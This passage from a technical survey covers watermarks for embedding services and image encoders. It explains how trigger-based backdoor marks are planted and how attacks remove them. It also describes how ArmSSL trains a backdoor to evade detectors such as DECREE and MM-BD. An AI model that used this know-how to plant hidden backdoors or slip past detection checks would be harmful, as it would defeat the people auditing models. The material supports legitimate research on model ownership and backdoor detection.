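In *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile*, Fei, Yi and colleagues (2024) traced another weakness of EmbMarker and WARDEN to the formula itself. The vector added to a text's embedding depends only on the text's trigger words. If "day" is a trigger, "Happy day" and "Sad day" get the same vector although they mean opposite things. An ordinary embedding changes when the meaning changes, but the added part does not, and an attacker can notice the difference.

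In the best case, their attack picked out at least 95% of the marked texts, which a thief could then leave out of the training data. For copies trained this way, EmbMarker's p-value rose to about 0.1, from a range of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$, while classifiers lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy. WARDEN resisted the attack better, with p-values around 0.01. These are low enough to identify a copy at a threshold of 0.05, but not at the 0.005 that Peng and colleagues had used.

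VLPMarker, which Yuanmin Tang and colleagues proposed in 2023, extends the trigger approach to encoders that handle both pictures and text. Customers use such an encoder to compare a picture's embedding with those of possible captions, so a mark must not disturb the comparison. If a caption contains one EmbMarker trigger and the target is at right angles to both the caption's and the picture's embeddings, the caption's similarity to the picture falls to 0.95 of its true value. A slightly worse caption without a trigger could then rank above it.

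### RegionMarker: an area of meaning as the trigger

In the schemes of 2025 and 2026, whether the company alters a text's embedding depends on the text's meaning. *RegionMarker* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compresses each embedding to four numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Four secret planes then divide this four-dimensional space into $2^4 = 16$ regions. Each plane gives one binary digit, 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so each region has a four-digit code such as 1011.

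The company marks about a fifth of the regions, which means three of the 16, and gives each its own target $w_r$, the embedding of a secret text. A text that falls in region $r$ gets

$$v' = \frac{0.8\,v + 0.2\,w_r}{\lVert 0.8\,v + 0.2\,w_r \rVert}$$

Rewording a text rarely changes its meaning much, so the new version usually stays in the same region and gets the same mark. To test a suspect model, the company compares texts from a marked region with texts from unmarked regions, using the suspect's own embedding of the secret text as the target. It repeats this for each marked region and keeps the lowest p-value.

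The mark was detectable on all four datasets, including after CSE, rewording and changes to the order or number of the dimensions. It also remained after further training. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy made with SST-2 texts on each of the other three datasets and still found a difference in cosine of 0.04 to 0.09. Copies built on Qwen2, a language model with a different architecture, also inherited the mark. However, CSE removed the mark on SST-2 when Yang and colleagues gave every region the same target.

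Marking by region creates a new risk of false accusation, because texts in one region resemble each other. If the secret text is about sport and the marked region contains mostly sports news, any good encoder will place the region's texts close to the target. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, rebuilt RegionMarker from its description, since no official code existed, and ran it on unmarked models. RegionMarker wrongly found a mark on Enron, AG News and MIND, with p-values below 0.006 on Enron and below $10^{-10}$ on the other two.

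The rebuilt version may differ from the original, but a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. *From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of its own scheme with regions and one fixed target, which flagged unmarked models on all four datasets. On SST-2 and Enron, the texts from marked regions were further from the target than the others. The test still gave a positive result because it responds to a difference between the two groups in either direction.

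### SemMark: a different mark for every text

Li and colleagues' solution, SemMark, gives each text its own target. Six secret planes divide the compressed space into 64 regions, and the company marks half of them. A small neural network $M$ turns the embedding $v$ of a text into a signal $M(v)$, which takes the place of the fixed target. Training lowers two losses:

$$L_d = \sum_{i,j} \big| \phi(\cos(v_i, v_j)) - \cos(M(v_i), M(v_j)) \big|, \qquad L_b = \sum_i \big| 0.5 - \cos(v_i, M(v_i)) \big|$$

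The function $\phi$ magnifies how far each similarity is from the average. Lowering $L_d$ therefore gives similar texts similar signals and dissimilar texts more distinct ones, so there is no common vector for an attacker to recover. Lowering $L_b$ keeps the cosine similarity between each signal and its own embedding at about 0.5.

$L_b$ also deals with the false positives. The test measures the cosine between the suspect's embedding of each text and the signal $M(v)$ for that text. In an unmarked copy, that cosine should be about 0.5 whether the text comes from a marked or an unmarked region. In the experiments, the average cosines for the two kinds of region differed by less than 0.001 in unmarked copies, and every p-value was above 0.17.

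The signal's weight ranges from 0.25 to 0.30. Texts whose embeddings are far from their neighbours get a higher weight, on the reasoning that a change is harder to notice when there is little to compare it with.

The company can run the test with ordinary sentences, which a thief would struggle to recognise. Queries made only of trigger words stand out, and Li and colleagues trained a detector that caught at least 98% of those used by EmbMarker and WARDEN. Both schemes failed on every dataset if the suspect service returned unrelated embeddings for the queries it recognised. The detector caught between 1% and 12% of SemMark's queries on three datasets and 62% on Enron, where the difference in cosine shrank to 0.001. The p-value there was still below $10^{-10}$, but with such a small difference it may reflect something other than closeness to the signals. The main experiments also covered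 CSE and reducing the number of dimensions, but not rewording.

### GeoMark: scattered triggers, one target

Chen and colleagues returned to a single target in GeoMark, but kept it well away from the texts that receive it. The target $w$ is again the embedding of a real text. The company then picks five anchors from its collection of embeddings, one after another:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{v}\; \min_{s \,\in\, \{w,\, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}\}} \lVert v - s \rVert$$

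The first anchor is the embedding furthest from the target. Each later anchor is the embedding furthest from its nearest neighbour among the target and the earlier anchors. The company draws a circle around each anchor just wide enough to contain 4% of the collection, so at most 20% of texts fall in a marked area. Each of those texts gets $v + 0.4w$, scaled to length 1, even if it is inside more than one circle.

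Choosing anchors far from the target $w$ protects innocent services from false accusations. On three of the four datasets, an unmarked model placed texts near the anchors further from $w$ than other texts, by 0.01 to 0.03 in cosine. The test is one-sided, so it counts only a shift towards $w$, and p-values for unmarked models were above 0.38 on SST-2 and above 0.87 elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues chose the anchors at random instead, some individual runs on unmarked models gave p-values below 0.05. However, a copy must make up the initial distance before the test can detect its mark.

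GeoMark also survived CSE, which had defeated RegionMarker's single-target version on SST-2. Chen and colleagues credit the variety of the marked texts, which come from five separate areas. A stronger mark may also have helped, since adding $0.4w$ to $v$ gives the target a 29% share, compared with 20% in RegionMarker.

### Results of the three schemes on the same datasets

The first table gives the difference in cosine on a copy that nobody has attacked, and then the quality of the marked embeddings:

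| Measure and scheme | SST-2 | MIND | AG News | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in cosine, RegionMarker | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.197 | 0.119 |
| Difference in cosine, SemMark | 0.037 | 0.155 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| Difference in cosine, GeoMark | 0.033 | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.053 |
| Classifier accuracy, RegionMarker | 93.23% | 77.19% | 93.64% | 94.67% |
| Classifier accuracy, SemMark | 93.31% | 77.25% | 93.45% | 94.45% |
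| Classifier accuracy, GeoMark | 93.23% | 77.21% | 93.45% | 94.72% |
| Cosine with true embedding, SemMark | 0.964 | 0.945 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Cosine with true embedding, GeoMark | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.980 |

RegionMarker's embeddings kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 on all four datasets, and the marks lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Unmarked embeddings had accuracies of 93.39% to 93.54% on SST-2, 77.21% to 77.33% on MIND, 93.43% to 93.73% on AG News and 94.75% to 94.92% on Enron.

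The cosine figures probably describe only the texts that the company altered. If a SemMark signal has a cosine of 0.5 with the original embedding and is mixed in with a weight of 0.25 to 0.30, the altered embedding has a cosine of 0.956 to 0.971 with the original, close to the figures in the table. An average over all texts would be higher, because half of them are unchanged, but a customer whose texts cluster in a marked area would see the full change.

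Marked embeddings can remain useful even when their cosine similarity to the originals is low. For WET, Li and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.27 to 0.29, and Chen and colleagues measured one close to zero, yet classifiers lost less than a point of accuracy. Customers compare marked embeddings with one another, so changing all of them in the same way can leave the comparisons nearly intact. Quality would suffer if a customer mixed new embeddings with ones stored before the company introduced the mark. These results also come only from simple classification tasks. Shetty and colleagues suggest testing search and text generation, where small changes in similarity could matter more.

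The second table gives the weakest detection result on any of the four datasets, as an upper limit on the p-value:

| Treatment of the copy | RegionMarker | SemMark | GeoMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| CSE | 0.05 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Reworded texts | $10^{-3}$ | not in the main tests | 0.002 |
| Changed order or number of dimensions | 0.02 | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-7}$ |

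All three groups accept any p-value below 0.05 as proof, ten times the limit that Peng and colleagues set in 2023. RegionMarker's results after CSE and after changes to the dimensions depend on that choice.

The papers also disagree about older schemes. After CSE, WARDEN failed on Enron and AG News in Yang and colleagues' tests, only on MIND in Chen and colleagues' tests, and on no dataset in Li and colleagues' tests. Yang and colleagues used two targets for WARDEN and Li and colleagues used four, which may explain part of the difference. Each new scheme passed every test its own designers reported, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an independent benchmark would be.

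The unmarked models in these experiments were also copies, trained on the same service's embeddings without the mark. They show that the test responds to the mark rather than to copying itself. Like AWEncoder's clean models, they don't show how an independently trained encoder would score.

### A copy that returns only labels

All of these tests need embeddings. Peng and colleagues assume that the thief opens a rival embedding service, which the company can query like any customer. The experiments use classifiers to measure quality, and even RegionMarker's fine-tuned copies were tested through their embeddings. If the thief instead sells a spam filter built on the copy, the company sees only "spam" or "not spam" and has no embedding to compare with its target.

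For WET, some algebra shows that the labels may contain no trace of the mark. Suppose the filter is a linear classifier with one row of weights $u_k$ for each label. Its score for label $k$ on a marked embedding is

$$u_k \cdot \frac{Tv}{\lVert Tv \rVert} = \frac{(T^{\top} u_k) \cdot v}{\lVert Tv \rVert}$$

The denominator is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label scores highest. The filter therefore gives the same answers on marked embeddings as a filter with rows $T^{\top} u_k$ gives on unmarked ones. Anyone who sees only the answers can't tell the two filters apart.

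The trigger and region schemes move marked texts towards a target, and a classifier could in principle react to that movement. Lv and colleagues' entropy test detects this kind of movement, but it works when the embeddings of triggered inputs nearly coincide, as SSL-WM's do. In the copies described here, marked texts are closer to the target than other texts by 0.03 to 0.20, which would rarely push them all into one class. Moving them closer would make the mark easier to detect from labels, but it would also change the answers paying customers get from their own classifiers.

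## 2023 to 2026: finding the marks, and a design meant to hide them

An owner can read SSL-WM's mark from labels alone because the encoder gives every triggered input nearly the same embedding. A thief who has copied the weights can also compute embeddings and may notice this similarity. Lv and colleagues therefore ran existing backdoor detectors on their marked models and reported that none found the mark.

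### Detectors made for classifiers

Neural Cleanse and ABS both inspect a finished classifier. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the classifier assign any picture to that class, and it flags the classifier if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest. ABS looks for individual neurons that can force a particular prediction and builds a candidate trigger from them.

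Lv and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and ABS on CIFAR-10 classifiers built on four marked encoders. Neural Cleanse flagged three of the classifiers and ABS flagged two. The researchers still count these detections as failures, because the patterns the tools reconstructed looked nothing like the real trigger. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the area two patterns share divided by the area they cover together. It was 0 for every Neural Cleanse pattern, and 0.090 and 0.065 for the two from ABS. The researchers also tried to clean the classifiers with the Neural Cleanse patterns, by retraining and by pruning, but the lowest outlier index afterwards was 4.52, still above the threshold of 3.

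So a thief could not have removed the mark with these tools. It is less clear whether the mark stayed hidden, because a thief who gets an alarm on three encoders out of four has reason to suspect all of them. The paper doesn't report alarm rates for classifiers built on clean encoders, which would help to settle this.

A third tool, MNTD, is a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored networks to tell them apart. It detected none of the marked encoders. Lv and colleagues used the released version, whose example networks had been trained with labels, and suspect that encoders trained without labels are too different for it to classify correctly.

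Other tools inspect the incoming pictures. Beatrix, which looks for unusual combinations of activations, recognised 0.2% of the triggered pictures on average. The local outlier factor, a standard measure of how isolated a point is from its neighbours, flagged 1.38% of them, about the same share as for clean pictures. Februus cuts out the part of a picture that most influences the answer and paints over the hole. It lowered the outlier index on all four encoders, to 4.66 in the worst case, but also reduced accuracy by 2 to 10 points.

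The explanations for these results don't fit together well. Beatrix's designers suggested that it failed because triggered and ordinary pictures have entangled features in the encoder's last layer. Lv and colleagues give the opposite reason for Neural Cleanse's failure, that triggered pictures form a separate cluster, and their own plots show such a cluster. The cluster may also explain the result for the local outlier factor, which compares each point with its neighbours, because a triggered picture surrounded by other triggered pictures doesn't look isolated. Triggered pictures would be easier to detect by searching for the cluster itself.

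### DECREE: searching for one small patch

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, built such a tool, called DECREE. They first showed why the older tools miss backdoors in encoders. They planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 encoder, using a picture of the digit 1 from a set of house numbers as its target, and trained three classifiers on top:

| Classifier's task | Neural Cleanse index (alarm above 2) | ABS score (alarm above 0.88) |
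|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| STL-10 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both tools found the backdoor only in the classifier that had a class for the digit 1. SSL-WM has no target picture, so its cluster may not be near any class of the thief's task. Adapting MNTD would take a lot of computing time because it needs 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks to learn from. Feng and colleagues put the time to make one backdoored encoder at 48 hours, so the backdoored networks alone would take about 11 years of machine time.

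DECREE needs neither a classifier nor labels. It relies on the trigger making pictures' embeddings far more similar to each other on a backdoored encoder than on a clean one. Adding the trigger to 1,024 random CIFAR-10 pictures raised the average cosine similarity between two pictures' embeddings from 0.22 to 0.29 on a clean encoder, and from 0.24 to 0.99 on a backdoored one.

DECREE searches for the smallest patch that makes the embeddings of many different pictures almost identical. Every encoder has such a patch, because one that covers the whole picture makes all pictures identical. The patch has to be large on a clean encoder but can be small on a backdoored one, which was trained to give all pictures with the trigger nearly the same embedding. DECREE reports a backdoor if the patch it finds covers less than 10% of the picture.

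Feng and colleagues tested it on 444 encoders. It caught 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and raised false alarms on 2 of the 111 clean ones, in 15 to 20 seconds per encoder. The search needs some ordinary pictures, but they don't have to come from the encoder's training data. STL-10 pictures worked for encoders trained on CIFAR-10, so a thief who has the weights but not the training data could run the tool.

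The test included only encoders with strong backdoors, which worked on at least 99% of triggered pictures or passed a similar test of strength. The researchers also found that DECREE may miss triggers spread over the whole picture. It doesn't handle text, so it can't be used on the BERT version of SSL-WM.

### MM-BD: a class with too large a lead

Once a thief has built a classifier on the encoder, they can check the classifier as well. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, look at how confident a classifier can possibly become in each class. Let $g_k(x)$ be its score for class $k$ on input $x$, and $K$ the number of classes. For each class $c$, the method searches for the input that gives $c$ the largest lead over its closest rival:

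$$r_c = \max_x \Big[ g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \Big]$$

The search starts from random noise, so it needs no real pictures and no guess about what the trigger looks like.

In a backdoored classifier, the class that the trigger produces usually has a far larger $r_c$ than the others. A simple case shows why. Suppose a classifier has one row of weights $u_k$ per class and gets every training picture right by a lead of at least $\gamma$. Its training set contains a picture $x$ of class $s$, and also $x + v$, the same picture with a trigger pattern $v$ added and the label changed to $t$. Then

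$$(u_s - u_t) \cdot x \geq \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad (u_t - u_s) \cdot (x + v) \geq \gamma, \quad \text{so} \quad (u_t - u_s) \cdot v \geq 2\gamma$$

The pattern has to cancel the lead that the picture's real content gives class $s$ and then put class $t$ ahead by the usual lead, so on its own it gives class $t$ at least twice that lead over class $s$.

To decide whether the largest value $r_{\max}$ is suspicious, the method fits a distribution $H$ to the values of all the other classes and computes

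$$p = 1 - H(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

The p-value $p$ is the chance that the largest of $K-1$ ordinary values would be at least as big as the one observed. The test raises an alarm if $p$ is below 0.05. Suppose an ordinary class would exceed the observed value only 0.5% of the time. With ten classes, $p = 1 - 0.995^{9}$, or 0.044, so the test raises an alarm. With 43 classes of traffic signs, $p$ is 0.19, so there is no alarm.

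The argument about the lead does not directly apply to encoder watermarks, because the thief never trains the classifier on triggered pictures. A mark like SSL-WM's could still produce a large lead, because its triggered embeddings lie away from all the ordinary ones and a classifier's scores tend to become more extreme outside the region where it was trained. Experiments would have to show whether the lead is large enough for MM-BD to detect.

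### Both tools against SSL-WM and SSLGuard

In 2026, Jiang and colleagues found that the triggered embeddings of SSL-WM and SSLGuard had a cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with only 0.85 for clean pictures of a single class. Two photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, and a good encoder keeps some of that variety. A watermark that removes all of it makes the triggered embeddings cluster more tightly than those of any natural class.

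They then ran DECREE on 64 encoders marked with SSL-WM, 64 marked with SSLGuard and 64 clean ones. It flagged every marked encoder and wrongly flagged one clean one. It also recovered patterns that closely resembled the real triggers, which Neural Cleanse and ABS had failed to do.

The SSLGuard result needs a qualification because the trigger in Cong and colleagues' design covers 35% of the picture, well above DECREE's limit of 10%. Either a small part of the trigger is enough to produce the response, or Jiang and colleagues tested a version with a smaller trigger.

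MM-BD did equally well against SSL-WM. On each of four downstream tasks, it flagged all 64 classifiers built on marked encoders and none of the 64 built on clean ones. The gap between the two groups may be narrow, though, because in the one example with published values, the marked classifier had a $p$ of 0.028 and the clean one 0.113. A threshold of 0.05 should flag about three clean classifiers in 64, so the test was evidently stricter here than its formula implies.

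These results contradict the claim that SSL-WM is hard to detect. They don't show how easily a thief could remove the watermark, since Jiang and colleagues did not try to train it away using the recovered triggers. But a thief may not need to remove it, because with a good copy of the trigger, the firm with the sign reader could reject any picture that contains it.

### ArmSSL: a mark without a cluster

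Feng and colleagues had already tried to evade their own tool by training a backdoored encoder to keep triggered pictures apart. The smallest patch grew to 14% of the picture, large enough to escape detection. But the backdoor's success rate on STL-10 fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, because keeping triggered pictures apart conflicts with making them all come out as the same class.

An owner doesn't need one common destination, however. It is enough that the trigger moves each picture a long way from its own starting point, as in the mark of Wu and colleagues. ArmSSL, the scheme that Jiang and colleagues propose, builds on this and adds training that hides where the pictures go. The steps are:

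1. Group the encoder's own training pictures into clusters by their embeddings. This needs no labels.
2. Pick one cluster at random as the source. Choose representative pictures from it, 200 for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and 500 for one trained on ImageNet, and make a second version of each with the trigger added. These are the probing pairs.
3. Take the embeddings at the centres of several other clusters as anchors, and assign an anchor to each triggered picture.
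4. Copy the clean encoder and train the copy with the four losses below.

Write $f$ for the clean encoder, $f'$ for the marked one, $s$ for cosine similarity, $x_i$ and $x_i \oplus t$ for the two pictures in pair $i$, $a_i$ for the anchor of that pair, and $S$ for the number of pairs. The first loss creates the signal that the owner will look for:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \big|\, s\big(f'(x_i),\, f'(x_i \oplus t)\big) \big|$$

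It is smallest when the two embeddings are at right angles. On an ordinary encoder, a small sticker hardly changes a picture's embedding, so the similarity would be close to 1.

The second loss gives the triggered pictures somewhere to go:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \Big(1 - s\big(f'(x_i \oplus t),\, a_i\big)\Big)$$

One triggered dog picture might land in the ship cluster and the next in the frog cluster. The two losses are compatible because different clusters already lie far apart. Feng and colleagues measured an average similarity of only 0.22 between two random pictures on a clean encoder, so a picture that moves to another cluster ends up nearly at a right angle to its original embedding.

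If the anchors worked perfectly, the triggered pictures would still form several tight clumps, one at each anchor. The third loss spreads them out. It uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two clouds of points by looking at them from many random directions. For each direction $j$ of $J$, training projects the clean embeddings and the triggered ones onto a line and sorts both lists of numbers. With $p^{\,j}_{(i)}$ and $q^{\,j}_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th smallest number in each list, and $n$ for the length of the lists, the loss is

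$$L_{\text{align}} = \left( \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(p^{\,j}_{(i)} - q^{\,j}_{(i)}\big)^2 \right)^{1/2}$$

Suppose in one direction the clean pictures land at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the triggered ones all land at 2.5. Both sets average 2.5, but the sorted lists differ by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the loss is about 1.1. The loss is zero only if the triggered pictures are spread out the same way as the clean ones. Jiang and colleagues took the idea from a 2024 backdoor attack.

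The last loss protects the encoder's usefulness by keeping its embeddings of the ordinary pictures in the training set $D$ close to those of the clean encoder:

$$L_{\text{ref}} = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

SSL-WM reuses the encoder's original self-supervised loss for this purpose. Jiang and colleagues avoid doing so because it takes more computing, and because self-supervised training blurs and alters pictures, which can damage the trigger. Their total loss is $L_{\text{ref}} + \alpha L_{\text{pair}} + \beta (L_{\text{anchor}} + L_{\text{align}})$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. They use only $L_{\text{ref}}$ and $L_{\text{pair}}$ in the first rounds of training, so that the signal is in place before the encoder learns to hide it.

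### Reading ArmSSL with and without the embeddings

An owner who can see the suspect encoder's embeddings sends it both pictures of each pair and computes the similarity of the two embeddings. An unrelated encoder should give values near 1, and a copy should give much lower values.

With classifier access, the owner compares the class probabilities that the suspect returns for the two pictures. Let $d_i$ be the change in probability for pair $i$, $\bar{d}$ the average over $n$ pairs, and $s_d$ their standard deviation. A paired t-test checks whether the average change is larger than an allowance $\tau$:

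$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \tau}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

The allowance covers the change that the trigger might cause in a model that is not a copy. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.15 for the smaller encoders and 0.2 for those trained on ImageNet, and they judge a model to be a copy when the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

Unlike SSL-WM's entropy test, this test needs no examples of the suspect's task, because the probing pairs come from the owner's training data. If the owner sends photographs of dogs to a sign classifier, the answers will be meaningless, but a classifier that wasn't built on the owner's encoder should give about the same answer with and without the sticker.

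ArmSSL has two disadvantages in return. The firm could reject photographs of dogs as irrelevant. The published test also uses class probabilities, so a firm could block it by returning only the top label, which would not block SSL-WM's test.

ArmSSL's p-values are often extremely small, and they shrink quickly as more pairs are tested. For an encoder trained on Imagenette and a classifier for the same pictures, 20 pairs gave about $10^{-7}$, 100 pairs gave $2 \times 10^{-36}$ and 200 pairs gave $8 \times 10^{-72}$. Doubling the number of pairs roughly squares the p-value, although the mark is the same. A tiny p-value is therefore evidence that the change is real, but it is a poor measure of how strong the change is. On the hardest task, CIFAR-10, 20 pairs gave 0.018, which is close to the limit. Jiang and colleagues recommend using 200 pairs.

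### Frozen transfer, fine-tuning and pruning

Jiang and colleagues tested 42 combinations of encoder and task under frozen transfer, using four self-supervised methods. The largest p-value for a marked encoder was $7 \times 10^{-17}$, while unmarked encoders gave values near 1, and the mark cost about a point of accuracy or less on average. They then fine-tuned all layers of the SimCLR encoders on the new task, or pruned the finished classifiers:

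| Encoder's training data and new task | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned | p-value, frozen | p-value, fine-tuned | p-value, 85% of weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 77.7% | 77.0% | $7 \times 10^{-17}$ | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| CIFAR-10, traffic signs | 76.4% | 78.1% | $2 \times 10^{-23}$ | $5 \times 10^{-24}$ | 0.0098 |
| ImageNet, STL-10 | 94.6% | 96.0% | $3 \times 10^{-21}$ | $3 \times 10^{-18}$ | $1 \times 10^{-11}$ |
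| ImageNet, house numbers | 66.1% | 95.6% | $9 \times 10^{-73}$ | $4 \times 10^{-33}$ | $7 \times 10^{-25}$ |
| ImageNet, traffic signs | 77.3% | 93.5% | $4 \times 10^{-60}$ | $1 \times 10^{-44}$ | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The ImageNet rows are more convincing. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on house numbers by almost 30 points, so the encoder must have changed a great deal, yet the mark was still unmistakable. The traffic-sign result for the CIFAR-10 encoder is weaker evidence because accuracy rose by less than two points, whereas Lv and colleagues had raised a similar encoder's accuracy on the same signs from 64% to 98%. The fine-tuning in this experiment probably changed the encoder much less than a firm intent on reading signs accurately would.

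Pruning 99% of the weights erased the mark but also cut the classifiers' accuracy to between 10% and 25%. When the mark was read from the embeddings, it disappeared at 85% pruning, which cut the accuracy of the encoder trained on CIFAR-10 from 86% to 41%.

Like ArmSSL's mark, the rotation mark of Dziedzic and colleagues forms no cluster, but it failed after fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures. ArmSSL's p-values after the same fine-tuning were between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-15}$, so a mark can avoid forming a cluster and still survive fine-tuning.

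An appendix extends the tests to DINOv2. The p-value was $2 \times 10^{-32}$ from the embeddings, $3 \times 10^{-25}$ through a classifier and $10^{-17}$ after full fine-tuning. The appendix has no information on whether DECREE or MM-BD would find the mark in this larger model.

Among the smaller encoders, DECREE detected 8 of the 64 that carried ArmSSL and raised two false alarms on 64 clean ones. MM-BD detected at most 4 of 64 on any task, and none on two of the four tasks. ArmSSL is therefore much harder to detect with these tools than SSL-WM. But both tools look for the effects of a cluster, and ArmSSL's training directly discourages clusters. Nobody seems to have tested it with a detector designed for what it does instead, which is to move pictures of one kind into regions occupied by other kinds.

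### A thief who knows the method

Jiang and colleagues also considered thieves who know part or all of the secret. One thief knew the trigger and used it to plant a second backdoor that sent triggered pictures to a class of the thief's choice. The p-values stayed below $10^{-23}$. This is unsurprising, because the test counts any change of answer caused by the trigger, including one caused by the second backdoor. Another thief had the probing pictures and the method but used the wrong trigger, which raised the p-value to $2 \times 10^{-10}$ in the thief's best case.

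The strongest thief knew the pictures, the trigger and the whole training method, and had some of the original training data. This thief removed the mark on two tasks, traffic signs and house numbers, but lost about 20% in accuracy. These tasks are the least like the encoder's training data, so a thief using the encoder for them would most resemble the camera firm. On the other tasks, the p-values came close to 0.05.

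Jiang and colleagues call such complete knowledge extremely improbable. That is fair before the owner tests the suspect, but less so afterwards, because the test sends a few hundred pairs of images to the thief's server, and each pair is the same photograph with and without the trigger. A thief who keeps the server's logs and notices the pairs would have both secrets. The owner can reduce the risk by spreading the queries over time and across several accounts, as Lv and colleagues advise for SSL-WM.

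All the evidence on ArmSSL comes from its designers, who also tested the rival schemes. They chose detectors that exploit the weakness their scheme was built to avoid. The SSL-WM and SSLGuard results are easier to trust, because DECREE and MM-BD come from other groups and existed before ArmSSL.

### Bit messages in CLIP and DINOv2

Two newer schemes instead hide a string of bits in large image encoders. *ActiveMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025) gives each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures its own random 32-bit message. A small network writes the message into the picture's representation at one of the encoder's inner layers, and a second small network, the decoder, reads it back from the final embedding. The method trains both networks together with the encoder's later layers, so that the decoder can recover the message while the embeddings stay close to the originals.

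How well the decoder recovers the message depends heavily on the layer where it is embedded. In CLIP, the decoder recovered nothing from messages embedded at layers 1, 2, 10 or 11. At layer 12 it recovered 94% of messages perfectly, and after fine-tuning for image segmentation it still recovered 98% to within four bits. Layer 12 is also where unusually large activations first appear in CLIP, and Chistyakova and Pautov suggest that later layers attend most to these activations.

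To check a suspect model, the owner has to insert the messages at that inner layer, which requires access to the inside of the model. *RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) removes this requirement by combining the message with the picture before it enters the encoder, so the owner only has to send altered pictures and see the embeddings. The method also makes several copies of each picture with random noise added and averages the number of wrong bits over them.

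A picture counts as a match if at most 5 of its 32 bits are wrong. A decoder that guessed every bit at random would manage that about 6 times in 100,000. The share of matching pictures on DINOv2 was:

| Treatment of the encoder | ActiveMark | RandMark |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, classification | 84% to 100% | 87% |
| Full fine-tuning, segmentation | 99% | 75% |
| 20% of weights pruned | 100% | 100% |
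| 40% of weights pruned | 50% | 100% |
| Independent encoders (two) | 0% | 0% |

Nobody had tested the earlier encoder marks on segmentation, which labels every pixel instead of the whole picture. Both papers also calculate that a copy has only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching on fewer than 750 of the 1,000 pictures. But a copy marked with ActiveMark matched on about 500 after 40% pruning, so the calculation evidently does not cover every kind of copy. RandMark's segmentation result is exactly 750 matches.

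Neither paper compares its scheme with SSLGuard or SSL-WM, only with general methods for classifiers, which did badly on a task they were not designed for.

### Which thefts each mark has faced

The next table shows what the owner has to see to detect each encoder mark and which kinds of theft researchers have tested it against. The text marks are the six schemes for paid embedding services described earlier.

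| Scheme | What the owner must see | Copied weights, then retrained or pruned | Extraction from the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSLGuard | Embeddings | Survived most pruning; no fine-tuning on a new task | Survived, with STL-10 queries |
| Rotation mark | Embeddings | Lost after light fine-tuning | Survived as a weak signal |
| Text marks, EmbMarker to GeoMark | Embeddings | No mark in the weights | Survived; attacks defeated some |
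| ActiveMark | Inner layers | Survived fine-tuning; weak after 40% pruning | Not tested |
| RandMark | Embeddings | Survived fine-tuning and pruning | Not tested |
| Mark of Wu and colleagues | Labels | Weakened | Not tested |
| AWEncoder | Labels | Weakened less | Not tested |
| SSL-WM | Labels | Survived full fine-tuning | Not tested |
| ArmSSL | Embeddings or class probabilities | Survived full fine-tuning | Not tested |

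Researchers have tested extraction only on marks that need embeddings, not on marks that work through a classifier. Jiang and colleagues treat extraction as a separate line of research, and Chistyakova and Pautov list it among the threats to RandMark but do not test it.

The marks that work through a classifier would probably fare badly against extraction, since none of them rehearses the theft as SSLGuard does.

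An owner could combine two marks, such as ArmSSL in the weights and GeoMark in the embeddings the service returns. That would cover a thief who copies the weights and one who resells extracted embeddings. A thief who extracts the encoder, builds a sign reader on the copy and returns only the names of signs would probably evade both marks.

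## How much accuracy and computing time the marks cost

All of these marks, except those that services add to text embeddings, change the encoder itself. Honest users therefore get a slightly different encoder, and the owner has to do extra computing. The designers usually report that the accuracy loss and the extra computing are both small, and for many encoders they are. But in the same papers, one sign reader's error rate more than doubled after marking, and one encoder took twice as long to train.

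### Why a mark can damage an encoder

A mark takes up some of the encoder's capacity, but large networks usually have enough to spare. Uchida and colleagues hid 256 bits in a classifier's weights without raising its error rate. Marks that an owner can read from a model's answers are more demanding, because they have to change how the model behaves. *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* (2022) cites three studies in which such marks lowered performance more than marks written only in the weights.

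Changing an encoder's response to triggered pictures also affects its response to ordinary ones, because it processes both with the same weights. Training the mark can therefore change how well the encoder handles road signs, just as fine-tuning on road signs can weaken the mark. The mark's training helps with road signs if both tasks call for similar changes to the weights, and does harm if they call for opposite ones. An owner who doesn't know what the encoder will be used for can't tell which changes to avoid.

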